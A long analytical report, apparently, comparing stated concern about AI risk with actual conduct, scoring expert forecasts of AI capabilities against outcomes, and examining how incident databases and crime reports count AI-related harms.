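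Comparing total spending on AI with spending on information security doesn't show whether companies take AI risks seriously. Gartner expects the world to spend $2.5 trillion on AI in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *From AI disruption to diffusion* (2026), which is about ten times as much as on all information security. But safeguards can cost far less than the technology they protect, as brakes cost far less than cars, even when people care about safety. It would be more useful to know how much companies spend on securing their AI systems in particular, and whether they spend more on the systems they consider more dangerous.

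The controls that companies place on AI are more revealing, because a control usually removes some of the benefit the company was paying for. An AI agent that has to wait for a person's approval is slower, and sometimes hardly worth having. Darktrace found that only 14% of security professionals let AI respond to attacks without human involvement, which is fairly good evidence of distrust even though it is self-reported. But these professionals may doubt that the software works well rather than think it dangerous, or a regulator or auditor may require human approval.

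Other answers suggest less caution. In the Cisco report that bloggers confused with Dark Reading's poll, 83% of companies planned to deploy AI agents, but only 29% could secure them. When Allianz asked how companies were dealing with automation's effects on their workforce, 49% chose retraining and 33% chose strong governance of its ethical side, such as privacy and job losses. This suggests that governance ranks behind several other actions, though respondents could pick only three, so some companies that didn't choose it may still have it.

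Insurers have to pay when they underestimate a risk, which ought to make their behaviour unusually informative. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. An insurer that adopts them gives up cover it could have sold, so it probably has a real concern about the risk.

But an insurer that excludes AI risks need not think losses are likely. Insurers can charge more for likely losses, but they struggle with losses that they can't estimate or that arrive all at once, as might happen if thousands of customers relied on the same faulty model. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism from commercial policies because they didn't know how to price it. An insurer might also adopt an AI exclusion to avoid a court case about what an old policy covers,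 or because its competitors have done so.

A price for AI cover would be much more useful than an exclusion. Suppose an insurer charges $20,000 a year to cover a single loss of $1 million. It breaks even when

probability of the loss × $1,000,000 = $20,000

which gives a probability of 2%. The insurer also has costs and wants a profit, so its own estimate is presumably lower than that. If it doubled the price while its costs and the competition stayed the same, one could reasonably infer that its estimate had risen. An exclusion gives no such number.

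Risk disclosures in annual reports are the weakest of these signs. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The number of boards worried about AI probably did not grow sixfold in those two years. American companies have to tell investors about material risks, and shareholders may sue if a company leaves one out. Adding a paragraph takes little work, and lawyers can borrow the wording from another company's report.

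Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of companies seriously worried about AI would include such a paragraph, and that 70% of companies without a serious worry would too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, so the paragraph is only weak evidence of serious worry. A company that reported a specific loss, or set money aside for one, would be giving much stronger evidence. The rise from 12% to 72% probably does show that companies use more AI and that their lawyers are aware of it.

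### What researchers ask for and what they work on

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. Some 70% said more, up from 49% in 2016, and AI Impacts adds that a third of respondents chose "much more". Yet respondents did not generally think Stuart Russell's problem, the machine that gives you exactly what you ask for, more valuable to work on today than others in AI. (AI Impacts has since published results from the 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so these are no longer ESPAI's latest answers.)

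These two results don't necessarily conflict, though people who think that researchers don't take safety seriously could cite them as a contradiction. One question was about how much society should prioritize safety research compared with its present level, and the other was about the value of working on a single safety problem compared with everything else in AI. ESPAI also defined safety research broadly, as any AI research that mainly aims to reduce risks, with examples such as making models easier to interpret and studying policy. A researcher who wants more work on interpretability but has little interest in Russell's problem could consistently give both answers.

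Wanting more safety research doesn't require much fear of catastrophe either. In the same survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Different random groups answered this question and the one about safety research, but if both groups were typical, at least a quarter of researchers want more safety research and also think that concerns about AI come largely from misunderstandings.

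Publications show what researchers work on. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. The share may well have changed since, and it depends on which papers one counts as safety research. Many papers on interpretability or bias would fit ESPAI's definition even if the word "safety" never appears in them.

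The fact that 70% of surveyed researchers want more safety research while only 2% of papers are about safety doesn't show that researchers are hypocrites. If every AI researcher wanted safety's share to double, and it did, it would rise to only 4%, and nearly all of those researchers could continue their current work. The 70% shows the direction in which researchers want the field to move, but ESPAI didn't ask what share would be right, so nobody can say how far the field is from what they want.

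There is probably some gap. A third of respondents wanted "much more" safety research, and an increase from 2% to 4% may be less than they wanted. But the size of the gap is much less certain than it appears from the two percentages. In addition, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that surpass people were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone who sincerely holds both views might keep building AI, just as a surgeon operates knowing the patient might die.

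### Four ways to explain the gap

Where people do less than their answers imply, there are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The answer cost nothing to give | Concern shrinks when people have to pay to express it |
| The harm falls on others | People guard against their own losses and neglect other people's |
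| Competition punishes caution | People who won't slow down alone favour a slowdown that binds everyone |
| The respondent lacks authority or a useful remedy | People with power and a workable solution act, while others with the same beliefs do not |

Respondents could answer ESPAI's question about society's priorities without saying which research should lose money, or whether it might be their own. None of these surveys tests whether their answers would change if they had to say. A small test would be easy, since ESPAI already pays participants $50 and lets them give it to charity instead. Its organisers could add a safety research fund to the options and count how many of the 70% who wanted such research prioritised more chose it. Giving up $50 is much easier than changing research field, so a high number would prove little, but a low one would suggest that many respondents don't act on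 their answers.

Allianz's survey gives some support to the idea that people neglect harm to others. Nine in ten respondents expected their companies to need at least moderate investment against cyber incidents, which would hurt the company itself, but only a third chose governance of privacy and job losses, which mostly hurt other people. The comparison is rough because respondents simply rated a need in the first question but could choose only three actions in the second. A change in the law would provide a better test, and Allianz notes that the EU's updated Product Liability Directive now covers AI and other software. If companies tighten their controls when they become liable for harm, even though the systems are no more dangerous than before, then the lack of liability had held them back.

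Extinction is an unusual risk because it would kill the respondents too. Even so, a company that delays a product bears the whole cost of the delay but shares the benefit with eight billion people. Selfish managers who fear extinction could therefore still decide not to wait.

Competition is the explanation that ESPAI's data can test best. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual objection that a cautious laboratory would lose to a reckless one. If competition were the main reason worried researchers don't slow down, most should have chosen slower progress. Only 35% did, while 39% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed. Competition may explain the conduct of some researchers,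 but at least half of those who want more safety research don't seem to want a slowdown even if everybody takes part.

It is harder to tell whether the leaders of AI companies act on their stated beliefs. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and senior executives from Google and Microsoft signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their companies went on building more powerful systems. Each executive may have thought that stopping alone would only help the others. But signing required little of them, and an executive may also sincerely believe that the world is safer if his own company builds such systems first. Each company's response to a serious offer of limits that also bind its rivals would be better evidence of what its leaders believe.

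Respondents may also have no useful way to act. A reader of the blog thezvi suggested that researchers see little extra value in working on alignment because they think it is intractable, either for now or permanently. This fits another ESPAI result, in which 57% of respondents thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI. A young researcher might agree that the problem is very important but have no idea how to start on it and need to publish something soon.

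This can be checked in ESPAI's published anonymous answers, because the same people rated the problem's difficulty and the value of working on it. Intractability would be a good explanation if those who found the problem hardest also saw the least value in working on it, but not if they saw the most. There is also some evidence that safety research in general does not lack promising projects. In *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of safety and security research for importance and tractability, and several areas were rated highly promising, including tests for dangerous capabilities and oversight of AI agents. These specialists had probably chosen the field because they thought progress was possible, so other researchers may be less hopeful.

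Lack of authority should matter much less for a chief executive than for a threat analyst with no budget. One could compare the two within the same company, but the big risk surveys are anonymous and nobody links the answers to later decisions. For executives, then, the available evidence can't really separate the four explanations, and several may apply at the same company.

### When conduct is the better evidence

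People's actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements are if they could have acted differently, would lose something by being wrong, and would have had little reason to act that way without the belief. A bank that turns down a profitable AI agent because its security team fears a breach meets all three conditions. A company that adds a paragraph about AI to its annual report meets few or none. Most conduct that outsiders can measure, such as total security budgets, falls somewhere in between.

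Survey answers are sometimes better evidence of what people believe than their conduct is. An analyst without a budget can't buy better protection or stop the company from deploying an agent, so her conduct wouldn't reveal what she thinks, but an anonymous survey might. The same is true of employees who obey a rule they consider pointless, because their conduct shows only what the rule requires.

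But a respondent who believes her answer may still know little about the risk and be wrong. The $2.5 trillion going into AI shows that many companies sincerely expect it to pay off. Some participants in Allianz's survey think the investment may turn out to be a bubble. If they are right, the investors will have been sincere but mistaken, and a company that spends heavily to protect itself from AI could be mistaken in the same way.

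## Have experts' forecasts of AI capabilities come true?

The most direct way to find out whether respondents are right is to compare their old forecasts with what happened. This is now possible for AI capabilities (what the systems can do, as opposed to the harm they cause), because several surveys since 2016 have asked about particular tasks and test scores.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first ESPAI, acknowledged that experts on politics had predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation, and that AI might be even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. But it noted that long-term progress in fields such as solar energy and computer hardware had been very regular, and suggested that AI researchers might be able to use similar trends to make forecasts.

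### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. Both experts and superforecasters expected too little, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports:

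| Test | Experts' probability for the actual result | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

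Much the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all four tests, so someone who didn't foresee those improvements would get every question wrong for the same reason. That makes the four results closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing all four results for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. This would make the experts look 65 times better informed, but the calculation is only valid if the results are independent.

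An earlier contest had similar results. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The superforecasters, from the forecasting company Hypermind, underestimated it the most, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and the pooled forecast of the website Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

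Despite these results, the experts did not win the XPT overall. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Many of the questions concerned other subjects, and superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

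The experts were closer on AI and further off on climate technology. The two groups were presumably mostly different people, but both may have tended to believe in the technology they had chosen to work on. That would make their forecasts more accurate when a technology did well and less accurate when it disappointed.

### Why simple rules did so well

Participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

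The no-change rule ignores the risk of unlikely events, yet it scores almost as well on them as a forecaster who knows the exact risk. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says 2% will get an average Brier score of 0.0196 in the long run, while a rule that always says 0% will get 0.02. It would take roughly 800 such questions to tell them apart with any confidence.

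The success of trend extrapolation is harder to dismiss. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but even the median wasn't clearly more accurate than extrapolating the trend. To predict next year's value of something that has changed steadily for a decade, it is probably best to start with the trend line and ask experts mainly whether they know of a reason the trend would change.

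### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. That would be useful because the groups disagree so much. Grace and colleagues cite the tournament's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The tournament therefore doesn't support the popular arguments that we should believe the experts' 3% because they came closer on AI benchmarks, or the superforecasters' 0.38% because they have a better general record.

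It doesn't refute them either, because a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, and luck hides correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from lasting skill. Suppose it is 20% and the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is 0.3. The observed correlation would then be about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a real relationship of this size would probably not be significant in the tournament.

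More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The ESPAI milestones

ESPAI asked about more concrete achievements. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Most of the 2016 survey's tasks were similar. A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities checked 32 of the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, and a review by the research group Epoch AI contains evidence about some later ones. The results for seven milestones are:

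| Milestone | Survey | Even chance by | Status in December 2026 | Source or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2023 | Met in early 2023 | *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2016 | 2026 | Met by February 2023 | *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* |
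| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2051 | Almost certainly met | Olympiad gold standard in July 2025, from the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | 2023 | 2028 | Very probably met by the end of 2025 | Tests of similar tasks, from Epoch AI |
| Build a website that processes payments | 2023 | 2028 | Very probably met | Success on three-hour programming tasks in May 2026, from the Forecasting Research Institute |
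| Routinely devise and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2023 | 2045 | At least partly met | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Met in November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

These seven tasks lean towards programming and mathematics, where AI has improved quickly and success is fairly easy to judge, so they aren't a fair sample of all the tasks.

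The most striking row is the last, on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026, about 24 years before 2050, the date by which the survey gave the milestone an even chance of being reached. The milestone requires a solution "without more input from humans", so whether the proof strictly meets it depends on how much people contributed. Either way, 2050 is hard to call a good forecast.

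An early arrival doesn't by itself prove that a forecast was unreasonable, because an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success much sooner. If the chance were the same every year,

P(solved within 3 years) = 1 − 0.5^(3 ÷ 27) ≈ 7%

Respondents probably gave a lower chance than this, since someone who thinks AI is decades away from a task usually expects almost no chance of success in the first few years. But with 39 milestones on the list, one surprise of this size would not be remarkable if the other forecasts had been about right.

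The order of the forecasts is harder to defend. Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house by 2040 and write a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference by 2042. They expected publishable theorems later, about 20 years after a bestselling novel, and solutions to the famous unsolved problems last. They seem to have ranked the tasks by how impressive they are when people do them. But an AI system can practise mathematics by having a computer check whether its proofs are right, and there is no such check for a novel.

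### The same prizes, two years later

LEAP's question about the Millennium problems, asked in August and September 2025, was easier to satisfy because AI only had to solve one or "substantially assist" in solving it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The proof came about 14 months after the survey closed.

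Those percentages imply an even chance by about 2037, so experts' forecasts had moved more than a decade closer to the truth since ESPAI, although part of the difference comes from the looser wording. A quarter of the experts thought there was at least an even chance by 2030, while another quarter put the chance by then at 10% or less.

Panelists who gave high numbers pointed to Google DeepMind's claim that it was close to solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and to AI's success at the Mathematical Olympiad. Many also argued that mathematics suits AI because its results can be verified. Those who gave low numbers replied that olympiad problems have known solutions and take an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.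 Others noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. This base rate was accurate, but it covered only years before AI could do research mathematics.

Some of the low answers may have reflected the prize's waiting period rather than doubts about AI. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, and many panelists thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet. A panelist who believed the question required an award could have expected the proof in 2026 and still answered close to 0% for 2027. This is as much a problem with the question as with the panelist, and it means LEAP's 10% somewhat understates what the experts thought AI could do.

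### The virology test

Forecasters made a similar mistake about a capability that matters more directly for safety. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's questions are about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030.

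OpenAI's o3 model already had one of the capabilities in the survey by April 2025, only months after the survey. The institute established this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The institute also thinks AI had probably reached another of the capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

When a forecast proves five years off within months, the forecaster has largely misjudged what AI can already do. These experts knew how difficult the test was for people, and most had a doctorate, but their work gave them less reason to follow each new language model. AI researchers can make the same mistake. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts*, one reader complained that ESPAI's 2022 respondents had predicted a wait of about five years for several milestones that ChatGPT met within months, and for at least one that AI had clearly met before the survey began.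 Asking respondents what they think AI can do today, before asking about 2030, would show how many of them misjudge its current abilities.

### Forecasts that came too early

The 2016 survey shows that researchers can also expect too much. By February 2023, eight of the 32 tasks in *Scoring forecasts* had passed the date by which the median respondent gave them an even chance, and AI had done only four of them:

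| Task | Years until an even chance, from 2016 | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 5 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 5 | No |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 | Yes |
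| Answer simple factual questions better than experts | 5 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 5.5 | No |

AI managed six other tasks, including writing Python and transcribing speech, before their even-chance date of 2026. Respondents' forecasts implied that AI would have done about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and the author judged that it had done ten. The totals were close because the early and late arrivals nearly cancelled out. AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

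Some of the missed forecasts may reflect laboratories' priorities more than the limits of AI. A commenter suggested that no AI had beaten the best Angry Birds players because nobody was still trying to build one that could. ESPAI asked what a well-resourced laboratory *could* do in a year, so the forecast might have been right even though no one had done it.

Judgements like these can easily change the overall score. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The score was 0.19 until the author accepted readers' corrections on two tasks, StarCraft and explaining moves in games. The author also agreed later that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good enough history essay, which would have made the score 0.24. The scoring method exaggerates this last change. Respondents had given the essay task a 10% chance of being achieved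 within two years and 50% within seven, so a straight line between those points gives 38% at five and a half years, the period the author used. But the author rounded down to 10%, which makes the score on that question 0.81 instead of 0.38.

ESPAI's respondents became more cautious in response to the slow start, just before some of the fastest progress the field had seen. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier.

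### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have a much easier job when the deadline is a year away. Epoch AI's review covers 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of that year:

| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
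| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. The SWE-bench forecast was too high, partly because some forecasters expected laboratories to tune their models for such a prominent test. The Cybench forecast was too low, and many forecasters had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous. The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an out-of-date figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a corrected figure and the fastest growth forecasters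 commonly assumed would still have produced only about $19 billion.

This group was not typical. The organisers recruited mostly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were not consistently too high, which is evidence against enthusiasm having led them to exaggerate. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, but a year of benchmark scores can't show which group is right about the following decade.

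LEAP's forecasts for 2026 also look more likely to be too low than too high. They concern the longest software tasks an AI model can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Task length is the time a human expert would need. In a survey between April 20 and May 11, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's forecast, and the record would have to rise only another 10–13% in nearly eight months to reach the other two.

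The experts' longer forecast, an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, is stranger because it implies a very sharp slowdown after 2026. The record would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, but then only about once every three years to reach eight hours by the middle of 2030. Individual experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power. It looks more as if people followed the trend for a few months ahead and then went back to a general feeling that 2030 is soon.

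The superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters had been the more sceptical group, so a rule that they underestimate AI more than experts do may already be out of date.

### Why capability is not the same as harm

It is tempting to conclude from all this that forecasters who underestimated AI must also have underestimated its dangers. That doesn't follow, because a forecast of harm has more parts:

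P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm, if AI has it) + P(no capability) × P(harm, if AI lacks it)

The scored forecasts test only P(capability). Someone can be too low on that and too high on the harm that follows.

The virology study, unusually, asked about both. Its median forecast for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

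Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that a forecaster gave AI a 20% chance of matching the virologists, and put the yearly risk at 1.5% if it did and 0.2% if it didn't. The total is

0.20 × 1.5% + 0.80 × 0.2% = 0.46%

AI then matches the virologists years early. If the 1.5% was right, the forecaster's total was less than a third of the correct figure. But if good safeguards keep the true risk at 0.4%, the total was slightly too high, even though the capability forecast was badly wrong.

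A test score also doesn't measure most of what an attacker needs. Someone who gets excellent advice about a failed experiment still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid being caught. Epoch AI makes the related point that RE-Bench's tasks are much tidier than real research. The official "risk levels" in Epoch AI's review are also mostly about capability. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its level for chemical, biological and similar threats to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did. The change reflected a judgement about how much help a model could give, and didn't require anyone to have been harmed.

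ESPAI's respondents don't seem to treat faster progress as more dangerous. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast of when machines could do every task moved earlier, but their average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

The experts' errors in forecasting AI capabilities matter to anyone who accepts their reasoning about risk. The biosecurity experts said the risk would be about five times higher once AI matched the virologists, and AI has now done so. Their 0.3% estimate is therefore out of date, unless they have changed their minds about how capability affects risk or think new safeguards offset the increase.

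Nobody knows yet whether 1.5% is a better estimate than 0.3%, and 2028 is unlikely to settle it. If the year passes without such an epidemic, that will only slightly favor the lower estimate, which implies a 99.7% chance of no epidemic, compared with 98.5% for the higher one (a likelihood ratio of 1.01).

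## Have predicted harms shown up in incident records?

Fraud, network break-ins and false news stories happen far more often than large epidemics, and several organisations count them. Comparing these counts with practitioners' predictions requires knowing how events get into each record.

### How the records are compiled

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether to accept it and group reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that does much of this automatically, searching news articles from around the world and using language models to pick out those that describe harm from AI. Both records probably miss events that nobody wrote about.

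The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which relies on reports from victims, received just over a million complaints in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of them (2.2%) "AI Related". These accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. A complaint only has to mention AI to get the label. The FBI introduced the label in 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

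Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, translates them into a common vocabulary. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches, meaning confirmed cases of data reaching an unauthorised party. Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points but warns that the data are a convenience sample. It also says that ransomware may be over-represented because so many examples are publicly available.

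### Why a count can rise without more harm

The number of AI incidents in a record depends on much more than how many occurred:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share reported × share labelled as AI

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 incidents happen every year. In the first year, victims detect 20% of them, report 10% of those, and mention AI in half of their reports, so 10 incidents enter the record. In the second year, those shares rise to 30%, 15% and 80%, and 36 incidents enter the record. The annual count more than triples because people pay more attention, even though the number of incidents is the same.

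Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Some of that rise is surely real, but journalists were also writing far more about AI, and readers were more likely to know about the database.

Wider adoption can produce more real incidents even if the technology becomes no more dangerous to use. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Over the same period, unauthorised AI use quadrupled as a share of the accidental insider actions that data-protection software flagged. If the total number of flagged actions stayed the same, incidents per AI user rose by only a third. Verizon's press release for its report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as employees using unapproved tools, but the report's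 figure includes approved ones.

The FBI's label can include scams that didn't use AI and miss scams that did. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to fake videos of celebrities. But a complaint about an "AI trading robot" that never existed would presumably get the label too, because it mentions AI. Other victims never find out that software wrote the messages that fooled them. The FBI notes that investment scams cost over $8 billion in total, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap between the two totals doesn't show it, because the gap would be the same if most of these scams involved no AI.

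Attempts to correct for under-reporting can make this worse. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) relays the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that online crime cost $148.2 billion in 2025, about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about 7.1 times the FBI's. It appears to have used one multiplier for everything, which assumes that victims of AI fraud are as likely to complain as other victims, and that those who stay silent would have mentioned AI as often as those who complained.

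### Blaming AI for the wrong things

Verizon's most widely quoted figure counts breaches in which attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw, but some coverage has presented it as a count of AI attacks. These breaches made up 31% of the total, up from 20% the year before. Verizon's press release described 31% of breaches as starting with such flaws "in an AI world". Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) called the flaws "AI-detected vulnerabilities". Thailand's cyber response team went further in the headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), which reports AI-assisted attacks in 31% of breaches.

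The 31% covers every exploited flaw, whether or not AI was involved, so it can't show whether AI contributed to the rise. Verizon's data also suggest another explanation. The typical organisation had 16 flaws from the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, and the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. AI may have helped attackers take advantage of the delay.

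In November 2026 people drew a similar conclusion from even less evidence. Within a single week, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Public discussion quickly turned to AI. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, the Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

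At least one case had an indirect link to AI. Organisations have been rushing to fix flaws that AI has found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed such a fix for the National Security Agency's outage. That outage might count as an AI incident in a database that accepts any event in which AI played some part, but it would not in one that requires an AI system to malfunction or attack someone. Software that searches the news for articles about AI and disruption would find many from that week whether or not the outage counted.

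### The 2017 poll at Black Hat

The oldest of the three predictions tested here comes from Cylance, a company that sold AI-based security software. It surveyed 100 people at the Black Hat security conference in July 2017. Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) reports that 62% saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI for offensive purposes within the next 12 months.

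The prediction became bolder as others repeated it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* reported that most respondents expected attackers to use AI against them, and TelecomTV's *"Weaponised AI" will be used to carry out cyber attacks* made AI a "primary means" of attack. The versions fare very differently against what happened:

| Version | What it predicts | Did it happen by July 2018? |
|---|---|---|
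| Cylance's finding | Hackers could well use AI | Can't be wrong, because "could" allows for either outcome |
| Cylance's headline | Hackers will use AI | Probably, since a single case is enough |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Hackers will use AI against the respondents | Unknown, because nobody checked |
| TelecomTV | AI will be a primary means of attack | Almost certainly not |

One possible case dates from November 2017, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Darktrace had found an attack on a client in India that used rudimentary machine learning to imitate normal behaviour on the network. The evidence came from Darktrace, which had a product to sell, but the claim is plausible.

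Cylance's own records are evidence against the strongest version of the prediction, that AI would become a primary means of attack by July 2018. According to Cylance's *Threat Report Discussion Guide* (2019), the two most common routes of infection in 2017 were still email and drive-by downloads, which install malware when someone visits a web page. Many attacks that year exploited flaws that had been public for more than nine months. The data behind that report stop at the end of December 2017 (Cylance, 2018), so they cover only the first five months of the prediction, but such a large change would have left plenty of other traces. In one of the first well-known thefts to involve AI, in March 2019, criminals apparently cloned an executive's voice to steal about €220,000 from a British energy company.

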